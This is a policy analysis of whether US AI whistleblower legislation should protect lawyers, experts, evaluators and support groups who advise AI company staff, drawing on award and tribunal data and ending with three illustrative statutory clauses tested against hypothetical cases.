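1. AI company staff need skilled help to report a danger lawfully and well.
2. Pressure on the people who help them reduces that help.
3. Present law leaves those people exposed.
4. A statute could protect them at an acceptable cost.

### Do AI company staff need skilled help?

Whistleblower law is hard even for specialists. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), gave an example in Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, a podcast about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The bill protects only a "lawful act". If an engineer gives the government trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law, the trade secret immunity for whistleblowers doesn't apply, so her report might not count as lawful. Bullock thinks a judge might excuse her on public policy grounds, as some courts did before the immunity existed. An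 engineer is unlikely to spot this problem without help, much less solve it.

For an employee with a safety concern, the company's lawyers are a poor substitute for her own. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's whistleblower channels run through its legal team, whose client is OpenAI.

The best figures on whether lawyers help come from two US agencies that pay for tips, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Alexander Platt, a law professor at the University of Kansas, used freedom of information requests to find out who had won awards from the programmes' start to 2020. He summarised the results in *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022) on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The third row below follows from the first two.

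| | SEC | CFTC |
|---|---|---|
| Number of awards to people with a lawyer, compared with people without | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Total money they received | 5 times as much | 28 times as much |
| Average award | About 2.5 times as large | About 14 times as large |
| Share of all award money linked to a single law firm | One-fifth | Two-thirds |

These figures cover only people who won awards, so they don't show anyone's chance of winning. If two-thirds of the people who sent tips had a lawyer, winning twice as many awards would mean they succeeded at the same rate as people without one. If only a tenth had a lawyer, they would have been 18 times as likely to win. Lawyers who work for a share of the award also pick cases they expect to succeed. In the journal article, also called *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex*, Platt writes only that people with lawyers "appear to" do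 significantly better.

Lawyers' connections to the SEC may explain part of the difference. About a quarter of the SEC's award money went to clients of lawyers who used to work there. The SEC received an average of 49 tips every working day in 2021, and Platt argues that its staff sort good tips from bad by relying on lawyers they know. No US agency runs an award programme for reports of dangerous AI, so an AI engineer's lawyer could not offer quite the same advantage.

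British research covers a different kind of case, in which whistleblowers claim that their employer punished them. The charity Public Concern at Work, now called Protect, analysed 2,969 employment tribunal judgments from 2011 to 2013. According to the Law Gazette, claimants with a lawyer won 44% of the time and those who represented themselves won 32%. Again, lawyers may have chosen the stronger cases.

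Whistleblowers as a whole did worse in later cases. University of Greenwich researchers examined about 600 cases from 2015 to 2018 in a study published as *Making whistleblowing work for society* (2020), a report for the APPG for Whistleblowing, a group of British parliamentarians. Only 12% of the whistleblowers whose cases went to a preliminary hearing succeeded, according to Protect's *Report ‘Making Whistleblowing Work’ into ET outcomes*. The study found that more whistleblowers represented themselves than had a lawyer, while employers had more expert representation than ever.

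In one recent quarter, none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded, according to *More whistleblowing claims, zero success* by the law firm Halborns. Many claims settle or end before a judge decides them, so that figure overstates how badly claimants do. But Halborns sees a widening gap between what employees think counts as whistleblowing and what the legal test requires. A lawyer can correct a worker's misunderstanding of the test only if the worker asks before reporting, because after a dismissal the worker can't change what they said or to whom.

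Early advice matters even more to people who want to stay anonymous. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, told journalists in November 2026 that companies can now search emails and computers to find a source quickly and cheaply, according to the National Law Review's *Protecting Whistleblowers Takes More Than Keeping a Name Out of a Story*. Many AI insiders try to stay anonymous. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. AIWI had documented fewer named cases than that in almost a decade.

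All the figures on success concern lawyers. Nobody seems to have measured whether technical experts, unions or support groups lead to better reports. The argument for protecting experts has to rest on how technical the evidence is. Ganz and Koch warn that an agency without technical expertise may be unable to respond to a report about AI, and they want every agency that receives such reports to have access to that expertise. Until that happens, someone outside the agency may have to explain the engineer's test scores to its staff.

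There is also no published survey of where AI company staff would look for help. AIWI and Coventry University have designed one for staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers what stops people from speaking up and which channels they might use. AIWI plans to publish a report.

### Does pressure on advisers reduce the help they give?

The idea that pressure on advisers leaves AI workers without help is mostly inference. OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits and the US government's action against Mark Zaid show that powerful organisations can put pressure on advisers. One effect of such pressure was that insurers refused to cover the Midas Project. But there is no documented case of an AI worker who went without help because an adviser was afraid.

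Bullock and Arnold similarly argue that fear of retaliation stops employees from coming forward. This argument is weaker for advisers, because an employee usually depends on one employer, while a lawyer has many clients and has chosen a job that involves fighting companies. A public fight with a developer might even bring a whistleblower lawyer more work. Ryan Greenblatt became a suspect in OpenAI's leak inquiry, and METR hired him afterwards.

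The inference is more convincing for people who help for free. Suppose a lawyer estimates a 5% chance that a developer will sue and a defence cost of $200,000. The expected cost is $10,000. A lawyer who hopes to earn $1 million from an SEC award can easily accept that. A charity that gives an engineer two hours of free advice about a danger that involves no lawbreaking earns nothing to offset the expected cost, and may not have $200,000 for a defence.

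A survey of lawyers and support groups on how often and why they have turned AI workers away could test this, but nobody appears to have published one.

### Is there a gap, and could a statute close it?

Most US whistleblower laws give outside advisers no right to sue, but their legal risk varies in practice. A lawyer in California, for example, has strong defenses against a defamation suit but could face a federal trade secret claim for helping to disclose a danger that breaks no law.

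The most detailed proposals for changing the federal bill would still leave out the engineer's lawyer. Gitau and colleagues, who include Ganz and Koch, make two suggestions that affect helpers. The first would protect people for "lawfully assisting any other covered person" with a disclosure or complaint, but the word "other" implies that the helper must also be a covered person. The second would widen that group to include people and organisations that have a written agreement with a developer giving them access to a non-public AI system or to safety information about it. This would cover many outside evaluators, but the engineer's lawyer has no such agreement.

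Ganz and Koch's broader guide does include the lawyer, as someone who assists a whistleblower. But it describes retaliation as disadvantage or discrimination "at the workplace", which poorly describes a lawsuit against an outsider. They separately recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures. If that immunity covered people who pass on a disclosure as well as those who make it, it would be more useful to the lawyer than the protection against retaliation.

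In the company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), three AI companies, including OpenAI, reported that their whistleblowing policies protect "individuals who assist whistleblowers" from retaliation. In the previous round (Future of Life Institute, 2025), OpenAI had listed only current employees and contractors. Its newer answer added helpers, research collaborators and suppliers, but not former employees.

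These promises protect outsiders less than they may seem to. The survey option could refer only to colleagues who help with a complaint. When asked which forms of retaliation it bans, OpenAI mentioned dismissal, demotion, pay cuts and harassment, but not lawsuits. An outside adviser also has no obvious way to enforce a company's internal policy. Still, the answers suggest that at least three developers don't object in principle to protecting people who help, which makes it harder for them to argue that a law would be unreasonable.

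How much a law would burden companies depends on what it forbids. Bullock and Arnold call protection for employees "minimally burdensome" because a company only has to refrain from retaliating. A ban on blacklisting an adviser or scaring off the adviser's clients would also impose little burden, since no developer needs to do either to run its business.

Lawsuits are harder to ban than other forms of retaliation because companies have a constitutional right to go to court. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not stop an employer's lawsuit that had a reasonable basis, even if the employer had brought it to punish a worker. A court might apply the same reasoning to a whistleblower law. If so, a general ban on retaliation would protect advisers from baseless suits but not from a plausible trade secret claim. To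 protect them from that, Congress would have to change trade secret law itself so that the developer had no claim.

### Are advisers safe enough already?

No employers' organisation or AI company appears to have published an argument against protecting the advisers of AI staff. The nearest example is from France, where the employers' federation Medef advised against protecting for-profit organisations as facilitators. In the United States, Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025) briefed employers on the federal bill and advertised a talk by its House sponsor, Jay Obernolte. The objections below therefore mostly extend arguments about employees, or about whistleblower lawyers in other fields.

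One objection is that advisers don't need the protection employees need. Lawyers have privilege, professional standing and the skill to fight a lawsuit. Whistleblower laws mainly address dismissal, and a developer cannot dismiss someone it doesn't employ. LawAI explains these laws as a limit on freedom of contract. An employer could normally end the job, but the public's interest in enforcing the law justifies preventing that, and the worker can sue for compensation or reinstatement. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the AI bill, also points to employees' fear of losing their jobs. If a developer defames an adviser or brings an abusive suit, the adviser already has remedies under ordinary law.

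Existing remedies protect advisers less than they seem to. Privilege protects what a client told a lawyer, but it doesn't replace lost clients or pay for the lawyer's defence. The freedom of contract argument also partly supports protecting advisers, because a law that stopped a developer from retaliating against an outside adviser would not force it to keep anyone on its staff.

People can also depend on a developer without working for it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, OpenAI listed METR and the US and British government testing institutes as evaluators with no material commercial dependency on it. It left Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio off that list, though it reported no governance ties with them. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators, and reported that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. An evaluator that needs a developer's money or early access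 to its models can lose them, much as an employee can lose a job.

This objection is therefore strong against protecting a lawyer with paying clients in California, but weak against protecting an evaluator. Still, requiring a developer to keep giving access to an evaluator it no longer trusts would be a large step, and few companies would then let evaluators in voluntarily.

### Could protection shield leaks?

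Outside advisers could increase the risk that secrets will reach competitors, a concern Bullock and Arnold raise about employees. Each adviser is another person whose computer a foreign intelligence service could break into, and a small charity can't defend itself as well as a large AI company. Some advisers work for competitors. The information itself may also be dangerous, such as a working method for a cyberattack or a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model. A court can award damages if weights leak, but it can't undo the leak.

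A law can forbid retaliation against advisers for giving advice without making it legal to take or publish secrets. A lawyer who wants to know whether a company misreported its tests needs the test results but doesn't need the model weights. Good advisers also reduce how much material circulates, for instance by telling workers not to attach documents to a first message. Workers who can't get advice may plausibly send everything to a journalist, but nobody seems to have compared how often workers leak with and without an adviser.

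The recipient of the final report matters too. Bullock favours protecting only reports to the government or within the company. A clause that protected advisers for helping with such reports would stay within that limit.

AIWI's position on going public is less settled. In July 2026, Ganz and Koch decided not to recommend protection for public disclosure in the United States because it would be "unprecedented". That same month, they and their co-authors proposed adding it to the federal bill for cases where other channels have failed or the danger is imminent and serious. There is a precedent among federal employees, since in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. If Congress did protect public disclosure by AI staff, an adviser could claim protection for helping to publish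 technical details, and the objection about leaks would be much harder to answer.

### Advisers' own interests and weak claims

Platt provides the best evidence that whistleblowers' lawyers don't always serve the public. They typically charge 30 to 40% of an award, plus costs. He estimates that lawyers and other intermediaries took as much as $300 million from the SEC and CFTC programmes up to 2020, nearly a third of what the programmes spent. By his calculation, the SEC could have used that money to roughly quadruple the staff who sort tips. He also reports that several former SEC officials now in private practice tell clients to gather evidence in ways that would be illegal for the agency.

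Platt wants reforms that would regulate private lawyers in whistleblower programs, according to The Regulatory Review's *Uncovering Private Lawyers' Role in Whistleblower Programs* (2024). Giving these lawyers a new right to sue might seem to reward people he thinks need more supervision.

Most of these problems come from large awards, which the AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not offer. Congress could also regulate lawyers' fees and forbid retaliation in the same law. Leaving companies free to retaliate is a bad way to discipline lawyers, because a company will retaliate against the lawyers who threaten it most, and those may be the ones who serve their clients best.

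Campaigners are a harder case because they may need publicity when an engineer wants a quiet investigation. Some laboratory staff at Denver's sewage works thought Adrienne Anderson's campaign served her own agenda rather than theirs. Protecting campaigners only for what a worker has asked them to do would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a worker under stress may agree to a plan that mainly suits the campaign.

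Protecting a wide class of people could also attract weak claims. Almost any critic of a developer could say they had once helped one of its staff. For example, a consultant who expects OpenAI to let their contract lapse next month could help an employee with a complaint, then claim the lapse was retaliation.

Some of the enforcement rules that AIWI and its partners propose would make such a claim more valuable. Ganz and Koch want courts to presume that any adverse employment action within 90 days of a protected act was retaliation, unless the company shows otherwise. They also want companies that lose to pay the worker's legal fees, but not the reverse. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of an organisation's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Both groups wrote their proposals mainly with workers in mind. If Congress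 applied them to everyone who helps a worker, a developer might pay to settle even a bad claim.

Experience with older laws is mildly reassuring about the risk of weak claims. Some environmental laws have let workers' representatives bring claims since the 1970s, and the Americans with Disabilities Act has protected helpers since 1990. Courts have rejected weak claims under both, including Anderson's. But nobody seems to have counted how many claims helpers bring, and Anderson's case lasted eight years before she lost. The risk of weak claims is a good reason not to combine protection for a wide class of advisers with a presumption of retaliation and very large fines, but a much weaker reason to give advisers no claim at all.

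### Could extra demands sink the employee bill?

The most serious practical objection is that a clause limiting whom companies may sue could reduce support for the federal whistleblower bill. In 2025 Bullock and Arnold thought the bill had as good a chance as any AI measure, because it imposed little on companies and had support from both parties. They had seen no substantial opposition from industry. Even commentators who usually oppose AI regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had reacted well to whistleblower bills. California's SB 53 lost its protection for contractors before it became law.

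Sayidali and colleagues argue for fixing the details now, because they often decide whether a whistleblower law works. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows how a narrow definition can exclude workers. Gitau and colleagues, citing a 2010 statement by senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act were dismissed, many because the worker's employer was a subsidiary of the public company. Congress corrected this in 2010, eight years after passing the Act. Supporters of a narrow AI bill can cite the same history as evidence that Congress sometimes widens a law later.

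The narrow version has not passed either, although Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent. A wider bill would not necessarily do better, because a single senator can block a bill under that procedure and each new clause is another possible reason to object.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to pass the bill and would prefer a stronger version. Putting passage first seems right, because employees face the more certain harm, and an adviser can do little for an engineer who is too afraid of losing her job to ask for help. If the bill would lose its majority by protecting advisers, supporters should propose that protection separately.

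### Is the case stronger for advisers who are not lawyers?

Lawyers have the best evidence that their help matters, but they also have the most protection already. For other advisers the reverse is true:

| Adviser | Evidence that their help improves results | Existing protection | Who can hold them to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | Moderate, with doubts about cause | Strongest | Courts and professional regulators |
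| Technical expert working with a lawyer | No figures, but a clear need | Partial, mostly through the lawyer | The lawyer who brought them in |
| Support group without a lawyer | No figures | Weak | Its board and funders, if anyone |
| Campaigner acting alone | No figures | Weak | Usually nobody |

The technical expert who works with a lawyer has the strongest overall case for legal protection. An engineer may be unable to make a convincing report without such an expert. Few people have the necessary knowledge, and many of them depend on access to developers' models for their other work. The lawyer can also control which documents the expert sees, which reduces the risk of a leak.

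Lawyers might need only a narrower change. If Congress extended the trade secret immunity to cover reports of serious danger, lawyers would no longer face the largest legal risk in representing an engineer whose employer has broken no law. A general right to sue for retaliation would help them less, except for those whose other clients do business with AI companies.

Support groups without a lawyer are more vulnerable, but a ban on retaliation wouldn't solve their worst problem, which is that a court could force them to reveal what a worker told them. Their records might need separate protection. There is still a good argument for protecting these groups, because if Congress protected only lawyers and the experts they bring in, engineers who can't afford a lawyer or find a free one would have to rely on the helpers with the least protection.

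## How could a clause protecting advisers be written?

The closest thing to a ready-made clause is a set of proposed amendments to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Gitau and colleagues wrote them for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a research group, and published them on 15 July 2026. The amendments would protect many outside evaluators, but not an engineer's lawyer or a support group. Covering those advisers too would require several more drafting choices, each of which has a drawback.

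### The July 2026 amendments

The amendment on helpers would protect only covered persons who help one another, so its reach depends on who counts as one. Gitau and colleagues would widen the group and give it stronger rights:

| Change to the bill | Effect on an outside evaluator | Effect on an engineer's lawyer or a support group |
|---|---|---|
| Cover anyone to whom a developer gives access to a non-public AI system, or safety information about it, under a written agreement | Covered | Not covered without such an agreement |
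| Replace "individual" with "person", which includes organisations | The organisation is covered as well as its staff | None |
| Treat as an "employer" any entity whose written contract lets it influence a covered person's work for the developer, paid or not | Can bring a claim against the developer | None |
| Let these covered persons go straight to federal court if the Labor Department's procedure doesn't suit them | Can sue directly | None |
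| Forbid employers to impede or discourage reports, including through confidentiality agreements | Protects its own reports | Indirect: the developer may not scare the client out of reporting |

Suppose the engineer asks a friend at METR to help her write to a federal agency. If METR tests her employer's models under a written access agreement, the amendments would protect both METR and the friend. If she asks Psst.org instead, the amendments would not protect it, because the developer has never given it access to anything. They would not protect her lawyer either, because the lawyer gets the test results from her and not from the developer. But they would protect a business that tries out an unreleased model under a written agreement, even if the business knows nothing about safety.

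The amendments might not fully protect even evaluators, because they keep the U.S. Senate bill's limit to harms that affect someone's employment or contract work. An evaluator who tests a model for free has no job with the developer and perhaps no contract for work. If the developer cut off the evaluator's access, it could argue that the bill doesn't forbid this.

The ban on impeding reports is modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. It would apply to any agreement that employees could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report, even if the company never enforced it. The proposed text doesn't mention advice, so a court would have to decide, as it would under the SEC's rule, whether warning staff not to talk to lawyers counts as impeding a report.

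The other amendments are mainly for workers. They would cover violations of state AI laws, protect people who refuse unlawful orders, count lost equity as back pay, and treat withdrawing visa sponsorship as retaliation. Managers who knowingly retaliate could go to prison for up to one year, or five years if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger.

Gitau and colleagues justify covering evaluators by pointing to a federal law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, that protects the staff of government contractors and grantees. They argue that people who inspect someone else's work need "protection that travels with their work". That is a good argument for people the developer invites in, but it doesn't easily extend to a lawyer a worker brings in without the developer's knowledge. A clause for lawyers therefore needs its own justification.

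### What best-practice standards offer

The wording in Ganz and Koch's companion guide would protect anyone who assists a whistleblower, not just covered persons. It comes from principles that Transparency International published in 2013. *A Best Practice Guide for Whistleblowing Legislation* (Terracol, 2018) reprints the principles and explains how to turn them into law. Under a note to another principle, people who seek advice should also have full protection.

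The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards* also include protection for people who assist someone using their whistleblower rights. The office cites at least one existing law as a model for each standard, but for this one it cites only the law on federal employees, which would not help a private lawyer.

Transparency International (2019) criticised the EU's definition of a facilitator for leaving out civil society organisations. It argued that the gap exposes them to retaliation and to pressure to reveal who a whistleblower is. Transparency International advises whistleblowers, so it has a stake in the definition, but an organisation that holds whistleblowers' names is an obvious target for such pressure.

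All of these standards leave open what counts as assistance and how a helper would prove it. A phrase like "those who assist" could cover a lawyer who spends a year on a case or a neighbour who lends the engineer a laptop.

### Whom to protect, and how they prove their role

A clause limited to lawyers would be the easiest to pass and apply, because courts can check who is a lawyer and professional regulators can punish lawyers who misuse a client's secrets. But it would leave out the expert who explains the test scores, and it wouldn't help an engineer who can't find a lawyer. Congress could include the expert by also covering anyone who works at the lawyer's direction.

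Another possibility is for an agency to keep a list of approved support groups and evaluators. Requiring them to meet standards for security and confidentiality would reassure developers. Romania offers a partial precedent, as Transparency International's national branch acts as a go-between for the power company Electrica. According to Terracol, the branch receives reports from employees, removes their names, forwards the reports to the company and passes messages in both directions. But whoever approves advisers can also remove them, and Mark Zaid's loss of his security clearance shows how a government could use that power against an adviser it dislikes. New groups would also have to wait for approval, and the list wouldn't cover a friend, who may be the first person an engineer talks to.

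A clause that protects anyone who helps would avoid these gaps but attract more opportunistic claims. The best safeguard is probably to require that a worker asked for the help. That would exclude a critic who acts alone and later claims to have been helping staff.

The law then has to specify what kind of request is enough. Adrienne Anderson lost partly because she couldn't show a "tangible act" by which workers had chosen her. Requiring a signed authorisation would prevent that problem, but it would create a document that names the whistleblower, and a court could order a support group to hand it over. Few people would think to sign one before a first phone call. Accepting an oral request would cover that call, but a friendly employee could falsely claim afterwards to have made one. A judge can test that claim by questioning the employee, in private if necessary. Accepting oral requests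 therefore seems the better rule for advice, while a lawyer who writes to an agency will normally have a signed engagement letter anyway.

Section 1057 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which covers consumer finance (reprinted in Terracol), already combines the two main wordings. It protects employees and "any authorized representative of covered employees", and it also covers acts by "any person acting pursuant to a request of the employee". An AI bill could copy both phrases, but it should define "authorized representative", which section 1057 does not. Without a definition, advisers could lose for the same reason Anderson did.

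### Which acts and which harms

The narrowest clause would protect advisers only for help with a report that somebody actually makes. This would give them a bad incentive, because a lawyer would be protected for sending a weak report to an agency but not for persuading an engineer that her concern is mistaken.

Covering advice about whether to report would fix this and create the underlying right that an interference clause needs. A Dutch law of 2016 offers a model. It required employers with at least 50 staff to have a reporting procedure stating that employees may consult an adviser in confidence. Companies and courts would sometimes struggle to distinguish advice from gossip, but it would help if the right covered only advice about a possible report under the Act.

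The clause should also cover people wrongly suspected of helping. If a developer ends a researcher's contract because it wrongly suspects the researcher of helping the engineer, the researcher loses as much as a real helper would. Serbian law protects anyone a retaliator mistakes for a whistleblower or for someone connected with one. The only drawback is that a few people who never helped anyone could sue, but they would still have to prove why the company acted against them.

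The list of forbidden harms has to include things a company can do to an outsider. South Korea's list, as Terracol reprints it, includes cancelling a contract or permit, taking away someone's qualification to handle classified information, and investigating someone unjustly. Each category ends with open wording, so a company can't get around the list by inventing a new tactic. A clause for AI should also list loss of access to models.

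Two of these harms need special treatment:

- *Lawsuits.* A ban on retaliatory suits would probably stop only baseless ones. Immunity is stronger because it removes the claim itself. Terracol prefers immunity to a defence for a similar reason, since someone with only a defence can still be dragged through court. A New Zealand law of 2000, since replaced, gave immunity to anyone who makes a protected disclosure or "refers" one to an authority. Similar wording could protect a lawyer who forwards a client's report. The cost falls on the company, which loses a claim it would otherwise have had over its secrets.

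- *Loss of access or contracts.* A developer must be able to shut out an evaluator that breaks security rules, so the ban should apply only if the developer acted because of the help. The law also has to settle whether refusing to renew an agreement counts. If it doesn't, a developer can wait a few months and let the agreement lapse. If it does, any agreement that ends could lead to a lawsuit, and developers might invite fewer evaluators in.

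### Who is bound, and what a court can order

The federal bill binds only those who pay the covered individual, so a clause protecting advisers has to bind the developer whether or not it pays them. It should also bind people who act for the developer, or the developer could retaliate through its law firm or an investor. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends covering anyone with authority and their agents.

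The broadest option is to bar "any person" from retaliating, as the Clean Water Act does. This would also cover an adviser's other clients, such as a bank that drops a law firm as a favour to a developer. But it would let advisers sue individual employees, including a colleague who sends one angry message. Congress could avoid most of those suits by limiting the clause to retaliation that causes serious harm.

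The federal bill's main remedies are reinstatement and double back pay, which would do little for a lawyer the company never employed. Terracol suggests that people outside ordinary employment should have immunity and be able to sue for damages over harms such as blacklisting. A lawyer could then recover lost fees and the cost of defending a retaliatory suit.

An unpaid evaluator is harder to compensate, because they lose no income when they lose access to a model. Damages could therefore be close to zero even if the retaliation was blatant. Congress could set a minimum award, or give the victim the fine that the company pays. Ganz and Koch favour the second approach, which they say California already uses. The July amendments also provide for fines, but don't specify that the victim gets the money.

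An evaluator may also need a court order quickly, because if testing before a model's release lasts three weeks, a judgment two years later is almost useless. The amendments follow a California rule under which a labour official asks the court for an order. Ganz and Koch would let the victim ask directly, which should be faster. A judge might still hesitate to make a company share an unreleased model with people it distrusts. A narrower order could let the evaluator keep its existing results and show them to officials, without giving it new access.

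The clause could also carry criminal penalties. In 2016 France made it a crime to obstruct a report, punishable by up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. An adviser wouldn't have to pay for a prosecution, but it would happen only if prosecutors took the case.

### Limits for theft, weights and hazardous information

LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could steal a rival's model weights by hiring one employee with access to them. Protecting advisers without limits would make this easier, because the company would only need to send a consultant to pose as the employee's adviser.

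A clause that lists what it excludes is safer than one that protects only "lawful" help, which is the usual safeguard and the one the July amendments use. Under the "lawful" wording, a developer could argue that handling trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law is itself unlawful, so an adviser could lose protection just when they need it.

"Theft" is also too vague, because a developer may call any copying theft. A clearer test is whether the engineer was allowed to open the file for her work. If she was, she could show her lawyer the parts needed to advise her. If she broke into someone else's folder, neither she nor an adviser who encouraged her would be protected.

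A clause could easily exclude model weights, because advisers almost never need them. Hazardous information is harder to exclude, because a working method for a cyberattack may be the best evidence that a model is dangerous. LawAI suggests that Congress could protect only reports to a designated government office that can handle secrets safely. The engineer could tell her lawyer that the method exists and what it does, then give the details only to that office. Her lawyer could not check the evidence, and her expert could examine it only at the office, if officials agreed. These limits would make it harder to advise her, but the arrangement would be much less risky than letting every adviser store a copy.

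For classified material, Transparency International recommends special reporting channels instead of a complete exclusion. An adviser would then need a security clearance, which the government could revoke.

### Three illustrative clauses

The clauses below are illustrations, and no one has proposed them to Congress. Each would be added to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and "report" means a report that the Act protects. Clauses B and C would also include the sentence in A.

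*Clause A: request wording*

> An act done by a covered individual includes an act that another person does at the covered individual's request.

The smallest useful change would make clear that a letter from an engineer's lawyer counts as the engineer's own report, as the nuclear and food safety laws already do for their workers. It would give the lawyer no rights, and it's hard to see why a developer would object.

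*Clause B: representative wording*

> Neither a developer nor anyone acting for one may sue, blacklist or otherwise penalise an authorized representative for helping a covered individual make a report. An authorized representative is any person or organisation that a covered individual has asked in writing to advise or act for them. The representative may sue for damages and legal costs.

Clause B gives a claim of their own only to lawyers with an engagement letter and support groups with a signed request. It does not cover advice that never leads to a report.

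*Clause C: interference clause*

> 1. A covered individual may consult anyone in confidence about a possible report.
> 2. No person may threaten or seriously harm anyone because a covered individual has used this right or made a report, or because someone has helped them do either at their request. Harm includes ending or refusing to renew a contract or access to an AI system.
> 3. No person is liable under trade secret law or a confidentiality agreement for sharing information in confidence with a lawyer, an expert assisting that lawyer, or an official entitled to receive the report, if the advice or report reasonably requires it.
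> 4. This section does not protect threats, publication, unauthorised access to files, or sharing model weights. It protects sharing hazardous technical details only with the designated government office.
> 5. Anyone harmed may sue for damages or a fixed minimum sum, and for legal costs and a court order.

Clause C protects the most people and would be the hardest to pass. Its second paragraph, like Australia's ban on retaliation, doesn't require the victim to be the person who helped. Its third paragraph lets the engineer speak freely to a lawyer, but if she gives trade secrets to a support group that has no lawyer, the developer can still sue.

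### The three clauses in practice

In the first test case, the engineer's lawyer sends test results to an agency. The results show a danger that breaks no law, and the developer sues the lawyer for misusing trade secrets. In the second, the engineer phones a researcher at an unpaid evaluator and asks for help explaining the scores to an official. The evaluator has a written access agreement with the developer. The researcher helps, and the developer cuts off the evaluator's access. In the last, the engineer asks a campaigner for advice in confidence. The campaigner publishes what the engineer disclosed, and the developer sues the campaigner and fires the engineer.

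| Who wants protection? | July 2026 amendments | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer sued over documents | No | No | Only if the suit is baseless | Yes |
| Evaluator whose access is cut | Probably | No | No, because the request was not in writing | Yes |
| Campaigner who publishes a confidence | No | No | No | No |
| Engineer whose confidence the campaigner broke | Probably not | No | No | Probably |

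**The lawyer's** situation shows why a ban on retaliation isn't enough. Clause B forbids the developer to sue a representative for helping, but a court would probably let the suit continue because the documents contain trade secrets, which makes the developer's claim plausible. Clause C removes the claim, provided the lawyer shared only what the report reasonably required. If the lawyer sent the agency 10,000 files when 20 would have been enough, the developer could still sue over the rest. Clause C also wouldn't stop a judge from removing the lawyer from the engineer's case for reading legal advice the developer had received.

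**The evaluator** is better protected under the July amendments than under Clause B. The amendments cover it because it has an access agreement, even though the engineer only phoned. The developer could still argue that losing unpaid access harms nobody's employment. Clause B might not have protected the evaluator even with a signed request to the researcher, because the developer punished the organisation and not the researcher. Clause C avoids both problems.

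The developer would probably reply that it cut off access because the researcher had broken its rules on contact with staff. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dismissing three researchers. Under Clause C, the developer could not rely on a rule that forbade all confidential advice, but it could rely on evidence that the researcher had passed on model weights. The court would need time to examine the developer's internal messages and find out why it acted, so the evaluator would still want an early order letting it keep its results.

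**The campaigner** has no protection under any of these texts, and should have none. The engineer asked only for advice, and the campaigner went public, which exposed the engineer to the retaliation the Act is meant to prevent. Clause C might still save her job, because she had a right to ask for advice in confidence and did not cause the publication. But if she also handed over trade secrets, the developer could say it fired her for that, since the immunity covers only disclosures to lawyers, their experts and officials.

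The result could change if she had asked the campaigner to publish. The July amendments would protect some workers who go public, including those who reasonably believe other channels would be futile. If Congress adopted that rule together with Clause B, a campaigner who had her written request could be protected for publishing on her behalf. Clause C would still not protect the campaigner, because its fourth paragraph rules out publication. Congress would therefore have to decide whether an adviser may do everything the worker may do.
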